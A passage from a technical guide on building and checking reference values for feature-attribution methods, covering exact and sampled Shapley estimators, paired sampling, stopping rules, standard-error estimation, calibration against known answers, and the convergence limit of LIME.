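There are also exact algorithms for some graph neural networks, and Thies and colleagues use one, GraphSHAP-IQ, for their graph datasets. Another option is to invent the value function. One chooses random amounts $m_T$, each of which $v$ pays out only when all the features in a set $T$ are present. Each amount is split equally among the members of its set, so

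$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m_T}{|T|}.$$

The three-feature example has $m_A=0.2$, $m_B=0.1$ and $m_{AB}=0.4$, which again gives attributions of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Synthetic problems like this can have any number of features, but the designer chooses their interactions, which may not resemble those in a trained model.

### From trees to neural networks

Testing an estimator on trees, where exact values take little computation, can expose mistakes. If the estimator fails to approach the exact values as its sample grows, its formula or its code is wrong. Passing this test may not be enough to justify relying on the estimator for neural networks.

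An estimator's accuracy at a given sample size may not carry over from tree ensembles to neural networks. A tree can produce interactions only among features on the same path from root to leaf. A sum of depth-three trees therefore has no interactions among four or more features, provided the output being explained is the sum itself and not a probability computed from it. Neural networks have no such limit. Many estimators are most accurate when high-order interactions are weak, so they may need more samples on a network than on a tree ensemble with the same number of features.

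Some estimators have a more direct advantage on trees. ProxySHAP and an older method, RegressionMSR, fit boosted trees to the sampled values of $v$, compute Shapley values from the fitted trees, and correct for what the trees miss. Fumagalli and colleagues note that this favours RegressionMSR on their tabular problems, which all use tree-based models, and that RegressionMSR did poorly on one synthetic problem with 60 features. Thies and colleagues note that their own method has the same advantage, so they also tested it on vision and language transformers, graph networks and synthetic problems, where they say it kept its lead. These tests are better evidence for neural networks than any number of tree datasets, although the transformers with exact reference values had at most 25 features.

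### Three sampling estimators

When no exact method applies, the main choices are permutation sampling and two versions of KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling gives unbiased scores because each score is a plain average over independent orders.

The original KernelSHAP writes each of its $n$ sampled coalitions as a vector $z$, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each feature absent, and computes two averages:

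$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_kz_k^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\,\bigl[v(z_k)-v(\text{none})\bigr].$$

$\hat A$ records how often each pair of features appeared together, and $\hat b$ records the outputs that accompanied each feature. The scores are then

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\bigl(\hat b-\hat\lambda\mathbf 1\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $\hat\lambda$ is the number that makes the scores add up to the right total.

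Covert and Lee observed that the drawing probabilities determine $A$, the long-run value of $\hat A$, so there is no need to estimate it. The diagonal entries of $A$ are always 1/2, and with three features the others are 1/6. Their unbiased KernelSHAP uses the exact $A$ and replaces $\hat b$ with the average of $z_kv(z_k)$, after subtracting $\tfrac12v(\text{none})$ from each feature's entry. The scores are then a fixed linear function of an average, so their expected value is exactly right.

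The same argument fails for the original version, which multiplies $\hat b$ by the inverse of $\hat A$, because both come from the same random sample. The average of such a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that the original is not unbiased, though on a technicality. There is always some chance that the sample contains too few different coalitions to determine the scores, for example if every draw is the same. The estimate is then not unique, so it has no well-defined expected value.

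The bias seems to matter very little in practice. Covert and Lee ran each estimator 100 times with 256 samples on 100 predictions from each of three datasets. For the census data, the original version had an average variance of 0.0007 and a squared bias that rounded to 0.0000. The unbiased version had a variance of 0.0208 and an apparent squared bias of 0.0002. Its true bias is zero, and 0.0002 is about what averaging 100 noisy runs would produce (0.0208/100). The bias of the original should matter even less as the sample count $n$ grows, because for an estimator of this form the squared bias normally falls as $1/n^2$ and the variance only as $1/n$.

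Using the exact $A$ makes the estimates much noisier. In the original version, if a feature happens to appear too often in the sample, both $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are too large, and much of this error cancels. Consider a model with three features that always outputs 1. All the exact scores are 0, and the original KernelSHAP returns 0 as soon as it has enough different coalitions to solve the equations. In the unbiased version, each score has a standard error of $1.41/\sqrt n$, which is still 0.014 after 10,000 coalitions.

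Covert and Lee compared how many samples each version of KernelSHAP needs to reach the same accuracy. They used 100 predictions from each of four datasets and reported the sample counts relative to the best version, the original KernelSHAP with paired sampling.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
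| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without pairing, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original. A proof of unbiasedness is worth little at that price, so the original is the better choice for a KernelSHAP reference. (The printed algorithm counts a pair of coalitions as one sample. If the comparison did the same, the advantage of pairing in model evaluations is half of what the table suggests.)

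The choice between KernelSHAP and permutation sampling is closer. Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired versions of both on an artificial value function with ten features. Permutation sampling had a clearly smaller error per draw, but Mayer and Wüthrich count 20 evaluations for each of its paired draws and two for each of KernelSHAP's. For the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

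Permutation sampling has an advantage over KernelSHAP when the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other. Any single ordering of the features then gives each group the correct total attribution, so sampling error affects only how that total is split within the group. KernelSHAP doesn't have this property. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, two of five features interacted only with each other. One ordering and its reverse gave the exact score of −0.8153 for the first of the two, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 samples gave −0.8593.

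### Paired sampling

Paired sampling follows each random order with its reverse, or each random coalition with its complement. In the three-feature example, the order A, B, C gives A 0.2, B 0.5 and C 0, and the reverse order gives A 0.6, B 0.1 and C 0. Their average is A 0.4, B 0.3 and C 0, which is the exact answer. Any other order and its reverse give the same average in this example.

It works because A and B produce a surplus of 0.4 together, and whichever arrives second gets all of it. Reversing the order gives the surplus to the other one, so each gets half on average. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single order and its reverse are exact whenever the value function has no interactions among three or more features. The pair is no longer exact if, for example, $v$ increases by another 0.3 when all three features are present. The last feature to arrive gets this amount, so the pair gives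 A and C 0.15 each and B nothing, but the correct share is 0.1 each.

In KernelSHAP, a coalition and its complement have a similar effect. The coalition containing only A gives an estimate of 0.2 for A's score. The scores must sum to 0.7, so the complement BC gives an estimate of $0.7-0.1=0.6$, and the average of the two is 0.4. In the same way, the pair B and AC gives 0.3 for B, which leaves 0 for C, so four evaluations are enough.

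Real models have higher-order interactions, and for years there was no general explanation of why pairing helps with them too. Fumagalli and colleagues studied PolySHAP, which extends KernelSHAP to fit interactions as well as separate scores. They proved that, for any value function, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a paired PolySHAP regression with all pairwise interactions, provided the sample is large enough to fit both. For 79 features, that regression has 3,160 coefficients, while paired KernelSHAP has 79 and can start from a much smaller sample.

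*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, which introduced a method called OddSHAP, offers a more basic reason. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

$$v(S)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)+v(D\setminus S)\bigr]}_{\text{even}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(D\setminus S)\bigr]}_{\text{odd}}.$$

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If adding feature $i$ to $S$ raises the even part by some amount, then in the reverse order $i$ joins the complement of $S\cup\{i\}$ and lowers the even part by the same amount, so the two changes cancel in the average over all orders. Paired sampling includes the reverse of each sampled order, which makes the cancellation exact. In an unpaired sample, the changes cancel only approximately, and the even part adds noise. The odd part of a pairwise interaction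 is purely additive, so only the separate scores remain to be estimated.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's large-sample variance, but they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, and each pair takes two evaluations. Their formulas also allow a comparison at an equal number of evaluations. The variance from single coalitions has an even component and an odd component. Pairing removes the even component but, with half as many independent draws, doubles the odd one, so it helps only if the even component is larger. Covert and Lee's results suggest that this is usually the case. Pairing reduced the number of samples by a factor of 2.5 to 14 for the original KernelSHAP, so it still needs fewer evaluations after those factors are halved.

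### Estimators that make poor references

An estimator for a reference run should have low bias as well as low variance. SGD-Shapley, one of the methods reviewed by Chen and colleagues, solves the KernelSHAP regression by stochastic gradient descent. It starts from a guess and adjusts the scores slightly after each sampled coalition. The starting guess biases the estimate, and the step sizes determine how quickly that bias fades.

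In a simple version of the method, step $t$ has size $\eta_t$ and moves the scores by $\eta_t\,z\,[v(z)-z^{\top}\phi]$, with $v(\text{none})=0$, before shifting them all equally to restore their sum. The average error then shrinks at each step by the factor

$$1-\frac{\eta_t}{2H},\qquad H=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}.$$

For 79 features, $H$ is about 4.94. With the textbook step size $\eta_t=1/t$, about 23 per cent of the initial error remains after a million coalitions. Repeated runs from the same starting guess would share this error, so their agreement would make the reference look more accurate than it is. Larger steps remove the initial error sooner but leave more noise.

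A reference can share the candidate's errors when both come from the same family of estimators. A long KernelSHAP run is a legitimate reference for a short one if both are correct. But if both use the same code and it applies the wrong regression weights, they will converge to the same wrong values. It is safer to compute at least part of the reference with a second method, such as permutation sampling, or to check the code on a problem small enough to enumerate.

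The two runs should also use separate random samples. If the reference's 10,000 permutation orders include the candidate's 1,000, the two runs share some error, and the candidate's measured squared error will be about 10 per cent too low.

### What published studies have used

The table lists what several studies treated as the true Shapley values. The evaluation counts are per explained prediction, except in the data-source problem.

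| Study | Number of features | Source of the reference values | Coalition evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Wüthrich | 4 and 10 | Enumeration | 16 and 1,024 |
| Fumagalli and colleagues, images and text | 9 to 16 | Enumeration | 512 to 65,536 |
| Fumagalli and colleagues, tabular data | 8 to 101 | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | No sampling |
| Thies and colleagues, small problems | Up to 25 | Enumeration | Up to 33.6 million |
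| Thies and colleagues, larger tabular problems | More than 25 | Exact tree algorithm | No sampling |
| *First-Order Efficiency*, images | 16 | Enumeration | 65,536 |
| *First-Order Efficiency*, data sources | 50 | Independent sampling run | 200,000 |
| Covert and Lee, one census prediction | Not stated | Sampling until convergence | Not stated |

Most rows in this list use exact methods, and only the last two rely on sampling. One of those two uses 200,000 evaluations, fewer than enumeration requires for 18 features, but a reader cannot judge the run's accuracy from the count alone. Covert and Lee use a convergence threshold for their run, which is more informative than a count.

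Some problems have no reference explanation. Thies and colleagues explain how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, combines about 60 to 72 image patches and words. They had no true values for these interactions, so they evaluated the explanations with deletion-type tests and a measure of how well the interaction scores predict the model's output.

### The cost of a reference set

The number of model calls needed for a sampled reference set is the number of predictions, times the orders per prediction, times the $d-1$ new coalitions in each order, times the background rows per coalition. For a model with the 79 health-survey features, explaining 100 predictions with 10,000 orders each and 100 background rows takes 78 million coalition evaluations, or 7.8 billion model calls. A small network that processes 100,000 rows a second would need almost 22 hours.

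Most of that work can be avoided by joint sampling, which draws one of the 100 rows at random for each order. The target quantity stays the same, and the run takes 78 million calls, or 13 minutes. The contributions vary more because they now depend on the row as well as the order. If both sources of variation have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the standard error rises from 0.002 to 0.0028 or slightly more. Doubling or tripling the number of orders would make up for this and still take less than an hour.

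Large image models need more computation. An image with 196 patches, a single grey baseline and 10,000 orders needs 1.95 million calls. At 1,000 calls a second, this takes 33 minutes per image, or 54 hours for 100 images, which comes to about $108 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Enumerating every subset of 16 larger patches takes 66 seconds per image. Sampling is affordable for a test set of this size, but 10,000 orders would be wasteful if 2,000 were enough, and too few if the scores were still changing.

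## Deciding when the reference run has enough samples

Too few samples leave errors in the reference and too many waste computing time, but the scores look much the same in both cases. Whoever runs the sampler therefore has to estimate the remaining error and check whether it is small enough for the intended use.

### A stopping rule and a forecast

Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error (SE) falls below a small fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

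$$\max_i \mathrm{SE}_i \;<\; t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

They give 0.01 as an example of $t$. Because the rule compares the error with the gap, the same $t$ can apply to a model that predicts prices in dollars and to one that predicts probabilities.

In the three-feature example, the scores run from 0 to 0.4, so $t=0.01$ allows a standard error of 0.004. The scores of A and B each have a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt n$, which falls to 0.004 at 2,500 orders.

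The same quantities give a forecast of how long the run will take. Multiplying a score's standard error by $\sqrt n$ gives $\hat\sigma_i$, the standard deviation per sample, and the run needs about

$$\hat N=\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i\hat\sigma_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2$$

samples. If the standard error is five times too large, the run needs 25 times as many samples. After 100 orders, A's standard error is about 0.02, or 5 per cent of the gap, so the forecast is 2,500.

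The forecast is itself an estimate. It would be about 3,000 orders if those 100 orders put A's score two standard errors too low, at 0.36, and about 2,000 if they put it at 0.44. Covert and Lee compared forecasts with the number of samples that runs needed, using $t=0.005$ for SHAP values on the census data. Early forecasts were too high on average, but they became more accurate as samples accumulated. One likely reason for the early overestimates is that the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard errors, which tends to be too high.

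The stopping rule can end a run far too early if the first check comes after only two orders. Two random orders have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing on whether A comes before B. When they agree, A contributes the same amount in both, the estimated standard error is zero, and the run stops with A's score at 0.2 or 0.6. Requiring at least 100 orders before the first check makes this practically impossible in the example.

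### Choosing the threshold

No single value of $t$ suits every purpose. Suppose someone only wants to know whether A matters more than B. In each order, A's contribution minus B's is either −0.3 or 0.5, so the difference has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For a 95 per cent interval around 0.1 to exclude zero, we need

$$1.96\times\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}<0.1,$$

which takes about 62 orders. This is a bare minimum, because the estimated difference comes out below 0.1 in about half of all runs, and the interval then includes zero. About 126 orders give an 80 per cent chance of a clear answer.

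Testing a candidate method can take many more samples. The last two rows of the table assume the reference should be ten times as precise as the candidate. That ratio is only a convention, since how much noise is acceptable also depends on how one scores the candidate.

| Purpose | Standard error needed | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate A from B at 95% confidence | 0.051 (for the difference) | 62 |
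| Meet the stopping rule with $t=0.01$ | 0.004 | 2,500 |
| Measure a candidate error of about 0.03 | 0.003 | 4,400 |
| Measure the error of a 1,000-order permutation run | 0.00063 | 100,000 |

A reference that just meets $t=0.01$ would be a poor standard for the 1,000-order run, whose standard error is 0.0063. The threshold should therefore depend on how the reference will be used. Once the evaluator has decided what size of error matters, $t$ is the standard error this requires divided by the gap. For the last row, $t$ is about 0.0016.

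Comparing the standard error with the gap can also be a poor test. If one feature scores 1.0 and the rest score about 0.005, then $t=0.01$ allows a standard error of about 0.01, twice the size of the small scores. If all the features have the same true score, the estimated gap is all noise and shrinks as fast as the standard error, so the ratio may never reach $t$. In both cases, a fixed tolerance in the units of the model's output works better.

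Milićević (2026), in *LandscapeSHAP*, gives a sample size that doesn't require an estimated standard deviation. If no single contribution can exceed $R$ in absolute value, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that

$$n\ge\frac{2R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

orders keep the error of one score below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, A never contributes more than 0.6, so an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent probability takes about 26,600 orders. A calculation from the actual standard deviation gives about 1,540. The guarantee therefore costs 17 times as many samples, and for most neural networks nobody knows a useful value of $R$. Covering all the features at once is cheap by comparison. One divides $\delta$ by the number of features, which for 79 features only raises the logarithm from 3.7 to 8.1.

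### Estimating the standard error

For permutation sampling, the standard error is the standard deviation of a feature's contributions divided by $\sqrt n$, as in the three-feature example. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Behnam Mohammadi, 2024) uses this formula in a study of language models that stand in for human respondents in market research. (Majid Mohammadi, who led the work on PKeX-Shapley, is a different researcher.) In one task, a model chooses between two flights, and Shapley values divide the log-odds of its answer among the question's 49 words, values and line breaks.

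To compare two pieces of the prompt, Mohammadi subtracts one's contribution from the other's within each order, then computes the standard error of these differences. This accounts for any correlation between the two scores. For one model, the scores for the two flights' travel times differed by 0.17 log-odds, with a standard error of 0.04.

Paired sampling needs similar care because an order and its reverse are not independent. One should therefore average the two contributions in each pair and compute the standard error from those averages. In the three-feature example, every pair average for A is exactly 0.4, so the standard error is zero. A formula that treated the orders as independent would give $0.2/\sqrt n$.

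The original KernelSHAP has no comparable formula, since a single regression turns all the coalitions into scores together. Covert and Lee's solution is to split the run into independent blocks of $m$ coalitions, where $m$ is much smaller than the total $n$, and solve the regression separately in each block. The variance between blocks shows how noisy an estimate from $m$ coalitions is, and for the full run they take

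$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac mn\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_m).$$

This requires no extra model calls, because the blocks use coalitions that the full run needs anyway.

The approximation assumes that the variance falls as $1/n$. For unbiased KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee derive this from the central limit theorem, since its scores are a linear function of an average. For the original version they rely on experiments, in which the variance multiplied by the sample count stayed roughly constant for several predictions from each of three datasets. Estimators of this form normally follow the $1/n$ rule once $n$ is large, but the rule can fail when the blocks are too small. If a block has barely more coalitions than features, the regression is unstable and the block estimates scatter too widely, which makes the full run look noisier than it is.

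Using the average of $r$ complete runs with separate seeds as the reference avoids this assumption. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation between runs divided by $\sqrt r$. For permutation sampling, averaging ten runs of 1,000 orders is equivalent to one run of 10,000. For KernelSHAP, the average has the same bias as the shorter runs, although the measured bias was tiny.

A handful of replicate runs gives only a rough estimate of the standard error. When the scores are roughly normal, the estimate from $r$ runs is typically off by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2(r-1)}$, which is 27 per cent for eight runs and 10 per cent for 50.

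The replicates must also vary every source of error. They should all use the same background rows if those rows are part of the target quantity, but each needs its own sample of rows if the rows represent a larger population. In the earlier example with 10,000 orders and 100 background rows, replicates that shared the same rows would give an estimated standard error of 0.002, while the typical error relative to the population value was 0.0201.

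A standard error can also be too small when a feature rarely contributes. Suppose an image model outputs 1 if any of 200 patches is visible, and 0 otherwise. The first patch in each order gets all the credit, so every patch has an exact score of 0.005. After 100 orders, about 121 of the patches have never come first, and their estimated scores and standard errors are both zero. Covert and Lee's rule would not stop the run here, because it uses the largest standard error. But someone who checked each patch separately would think the zero scores of those 121 patches were exact.

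### Why a flattening curve misleads

A popular alternative is to plot the scores during the run and stop when the curves flatten, as Levi-Yosefi and colleagues did for their relational databases. But a running average flattens even when it is still far from the true value.

Let $\hat\phi_k$ be a feature's average contribution over the first $k$ orders, $\hat\phi_m$ its average over all $m$, and $\bar r$ its average over the remaining $m-k$. Then

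$$\hat\phi_m=\frac km\,\hat\phi_k+\frac{m-k}{m}\,\bar r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\phi_k-\hat\phi_m=\frac{m-k}{m}\,\bigl(\hat\phi_k-\bar r\bigr).$$

Since $\hat\phi_k$ and $\bar r$ come from different orders, their variances add. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of a single contribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_k-\hat\phi_m)^2\bigr]=\left(\frac{m-k}{m}\right)^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m-k}\right)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1k-\frac1m\right).$$

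At $k=m$ this is zero for any $\sigma$, but the expected squared error is still $\sigma^2/m$. The table shows the typical size of each difference for A's score in a run of 1,000 orders.

| Orders so far | Difference from this run's final score | Difference from the exact score | Difference from a separate 1,000-order run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0190 | 0.0200 | 0.0210 |
| 500 | 0.0063 | 0.0089 | 0.0110 |
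| 900 | 0.0021 | 0.0067 | 0.0092 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0063 | 0.0089 |

After 900 orders, the score is typically 0.0021 from the run's final value but 0.0067 from the true value. Comparing the score with a separate run's result avoids this underestimate because the two runs' errors are independent, so the variance of the difference is $\sigma^2(1/k+1/m)$ instead of $\sigma^2(1/k-1/m)$. However, this comparison overstates the error because the difference also includes the second run's error.

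Plots of hourly changes are no better, because the changes shrink faster than the error. If each hour adds the same number of orders, the typical change during hour $T$ is $1/\sqrt{T-1}$ times the standard error at the end of that hour. In the 26th hour, the scores typically change by about a fifth of their remaining standard error.

The overlap matters little when the first run is a small part of the second. Mohammadi extended one 1,000-order run to 10,000 orders, and the largest change in any of the 49 scores was 0.063 log-odds. One score in the longer run fell outside its earlier 95 per cent interval, and about two would be expected to by chance. This is reasonable support for the earlier standard errors, because the variance of the difference between the runs is proportional to $1/1{,}000-1/10{,}000$, which is 90 per cent of the $1/1{,}000$ for the shorter run. The comparison doesn't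 measure the error left in the 10,000-order run, which Mohammadi notes is neither independent of the shorter one nor exact.

### Why a correct total proves nothing about convergence

Some users check convergence by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the prediction. As the three-feature example showed, though, permutation sampling gets the total right after a single order, even when the split is wrong. For the order A, B, C, the total is

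$$[v(A)-v(\text{none})]+[v(AB)-v(A)]+[v(ABC)-v(AB)]=v(ABC)-v(\text{none}),$$

because all the intermediate values cancel.

In Mohammadi's study, the scores matched the required total to within about $3\times10^{-14}$ log-odds in every set of games. When Mohammadi tested permutation sampling on a small game with a known answer, individual scores were off by up to 0.21 after 100 orders. KernelSHAP also passes the check on the total automatically, because it constrains its scores to add up to that total.

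The check can still catch mistakes in the code, such as a missing feature or the wrong value of $v(\text{none})$. It also provides some evidence about noise when the sampler draws separate orders for each feature, as IME does. With 100 separate orders per feature in the example, the total has a standard error of 0.028, so a large miss would suggest that the run is too short.

### Calibration against a known answer

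Mohammadi made the small game by dividing the flight question into ten spans of text instead of 49 pieces. Ten spans have only 1,024 coalitions, so Mohammadi could compute the exact Shapley values and compare them with sampled ones.

| Orders | Largest error (log-odds) | Largest error × $\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

The last column should stay roughly constant if the error is purely random. If the estimates were biased, it would eventually grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The increase is small enough to be chance, especially as each figure is the largest of ten errors. At every sample size, all ten exact values were within 1.96 standard errors of the estimates. Mohammadi doesn't claim the intervals would be reliable in general, which is sensible, since intervals twice as wide would have passed the same test.

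The exact and sampled values both used the model's stored outputs, so the test isolates sampling error. However, on the same model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the log-odds for an identical prompt could change by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts were in the same batch. Storing each output makes $v$ a fixed function, but another laboratory would get a slightly different one. Once the sampling error is well below the effect of this noise on the scores, sampling more orders has little practical benefit.

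Milićević calibrated on a simpler model instead of a smaller game. The study divides a classifier's prediction among more than 250 topological features of a point cloud, such as loops. Milićević derived a formula for the exact Shapley values of a linear classifier and used it to test permutation sampling on five examples, with eight seeds and 10 to 3,000 orders. The error fell as $1/\sqrt n$ in all five. The correlation between estimated and exact scores levelled off sooner, so relatively few orders were enough to show which features mattered most.

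Milićević judged 3,000 orders sufficient for the linear classifier and then used the same number for a nonlinear one. That is a reasonable starting point, but it may not be enough, because the number of orders needed depends on the standard deviation of the contributions, which can differ between two models trained on the same data. It differed even between examples for the linear model, whose five error curves ran parallel at different heights. A pilot run on the nonlinear classifier would have provided its standard deviations without requiring exact values.

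### More features, more samples

Mohammadi and colleagues used exact PKeX-Shapley values to measure how the required sample size grows with the number of features. They trained kernel models on synthetic data with 10 to 50 features and estimated the scores with a regression on paired coalitions, similar to KernelSHAP. For each prediction, they divided each score's error by the exact score and summed the results over all features. They then averaged these sums over 100 predictions. The last column shows this average divided by the number of features.

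| Features | Coalitions | Summed relative error | Per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | About 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 200 | Above 9.0 | Above 0.18 |
| 50 | 10,000 | Above 1.0 | Above 0.02 |
| 50 | 100,000 | About 0.05 | 0.001 |

Even per feature, the models with 50 features still had twice the error of those with ten after 500 times as many coalitions. This is partly because the table counts coalitions, and longer feature orders use more of them. In permutation sampling, 200 coalitions would cover about 22 orders of ten features, and 100,000 would cover about 2,000 orders of 50. For a given number of orders, the standard error doesn't depend directly on the number of features.

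The rest probably comes from the models, whose value function multiplies one factor per feature. Adding features therefore creates interactions among larger groups, and each feature's contribution varies more from order to order. A model whose features act mostly on their own might need hardly any more orders as features are added. The sample size for one model is therefore a poor guide to the sample size for another, even when both have the same number of features.

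These errors are also unsuitable for predicting the error at larger sample counts. From 10,000 to 100,000 coalitions, the error for 50 features fell by a factor of about 20, whereas the $1/\sqrt n$ rule implies a factor of 3.2. This may be because each error is divided by the exact score, so a single feature with a score near zero can dominate the average. Standard errors in the units of the model's output avoid this problem.

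Many published explanations use far smaller samples. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five audio-language models, which answer questions about sound recordings. They split each ten-second clip into 20 windows and computed Shapley values to see whether the answer depended on the windows with the relevant sound. They allowed 200 evaluations per question. Each random order takes 41, because the software masks the windows one by one and then restores them, so 200 was enough for only four or five orders. With five independent orders in the three-feature example, the standard error would be 0.09, and B would rank above A in 19 per cent of runs.

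Morais and colleagues ran each model only once and left the variance between repeated runs to future work. They make claims only about averages over thousands of items and don't interpret differences of less than about 0.05 between models' shares of attribution.

Averaging over many clips removes random errors from the scores, but it works less well for the share of attribution that falls on the relevant sound, because this share uses absolute values or counts only positive scores, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a window's true score is 0 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.09, its average absolute score is about 0.07 however many clips are averaged. The noise spreads attribution more evenly over the clip, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

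The five models had similar shares, between 0.26 and 0.31, although their accuracy ranged from 55 to 78 per cent. Morais and colleagues conclude that attention to the right sound doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. They may be right, but a rerun of 100 questions with 50 passes each would show how much of the similarity is noise. The rerun would take 205,000 evaluations per model, about 15 per cent of the budget for the benchmark's 7,000 questions.

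### A procedure

A hypothetical model has 79 features and scores between −0.1 and 0.3, and the candidate method has an expected error of about 0.01. A reference ten times as precise needs a standard error of 0.001, so $t = 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025$.

1. Do a pilot run of about 200 orders and find the feature whose contributions vary most. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.15.
2. Forecast the length of the run. Here it is $(0.15/0.001)^2=22{,}500$ orders, or about 1.8 million coalition evaluations. An extra 10 or 20 per cent allows for the pilot's own error. Since contributions vary from one prediction to another, each prediction needs its own forecast, or all of them should get the sample size of the most demanding one.
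3. Split the run into independent replicates, for instance ten of 2,250 orders, each with its own seed. For the most variable feature, the replicates' scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.0032, which gives their average a standard error of 0.001. If the spread is much larger, the pilot probably missed some rare contributions, and the run needs more orders.
4. Test the code on a smaller game with a known answer, for instance by keeping all but ten features at their actual values and enumerating the coalitions. Sample this game with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 orders, and multiply each error by $\sqrt n$. If the product keeps growing, the estimator has a bias that the replicates would not reveal. This test is cheap enough to do before the long run.

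## References for LIME, integrated gradients and random masking

A long run can also provide a reference for attribution methods that don't estimate Shapley values. As before, one has to know what the method converges to and how much error is left. For integrated gradients, that error isn't random, so rerunning the method with a new seed doesn't reveal it.

### The limit of LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour around one input. For an image, it makes copies in which it hides each superpixel, a patch of similar colour, with probability 1/2. It runs the complex model on every copy, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The regression coefficients are the attribution.

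With unlimited samples, every pattern of visible superpixels appears equally often. Leaving aside a penalty that LIME also applies, the coefficients therefore converge to the solution of

$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d}\ \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}^d}\pi(z)\Bigl[f(x_z)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^d\beta_jz_j\Bigr]^2,$$

where $z$ records which superpixels are visible, $x_z$ is the corresponding copy and $\pi(z)$ is its weight. This is the regression behind KernelSHAP with different weights and a free intercept.

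Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived an explicit formula for the limit on tabular data, where LIME divides each feature's range into bins (four by default) and records only whether a perturbed value stays in the original bin. Two inputs in the same bins therefore have the same limit, and moving a bin boundary can change it. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the corresponding formula for images. By default, a copy with $s$ of its $d$ superpixels hidden gets the weight

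$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

with a kernel width $\nu$ of 0.25. The width changes the limit, as the three-feature example shows.

| Kernel width $\nu$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.003 |
| Very large | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

A very narrow kernel gives weight only to copies with at most one feature hidden, so A's score is 0.6, the drop in the prediction when A is hidden. A very wide kernel weights all copies equally. Its scores match the Shapley values here only because the example has no interactions among three or more features. If a model outputs 1 when three superpixels are all visible and 0 otherwise, the wide-kernel limit gives each superpixel a score of 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3.

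The score of 0.003 for C is exact, even though C has no effect on the model's output. The score is nonzero because of the weights used in the image version of LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the tabular version, which uses different weights, gives unused features a score of exactly zero. They also show that a coefficient can cancel to zero at particular kernel widths, so a feature can score zero in a LIME reference even if the model uses it.

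LIME's scores depend as much on the segmentation as on the kernel. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel, each scores about 1/2 with a wide kernel. The scores also depend on the replacement colour. By default, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its own average colour, so hiding a nearly uniform superpixel hardly changes the image, and that superpixel can score near zero even if the model depends on it.

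LIME's default penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients. The constant stays the same while the total squared error grows with the number of samples, so the penalty has no effect on the limit, as *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) notes in a proof. The penalty can still shrink the scores in runs with few samples, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives this as one explanation for why measured scores were smaller than the theory predicted.

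If a penalty is added to the average error, its effect doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. This is the case for scikit-learn's lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on a hand-built linear model with known attributions. The mean squared error was 0.000 with no penalty and 0.005 with a lasso.

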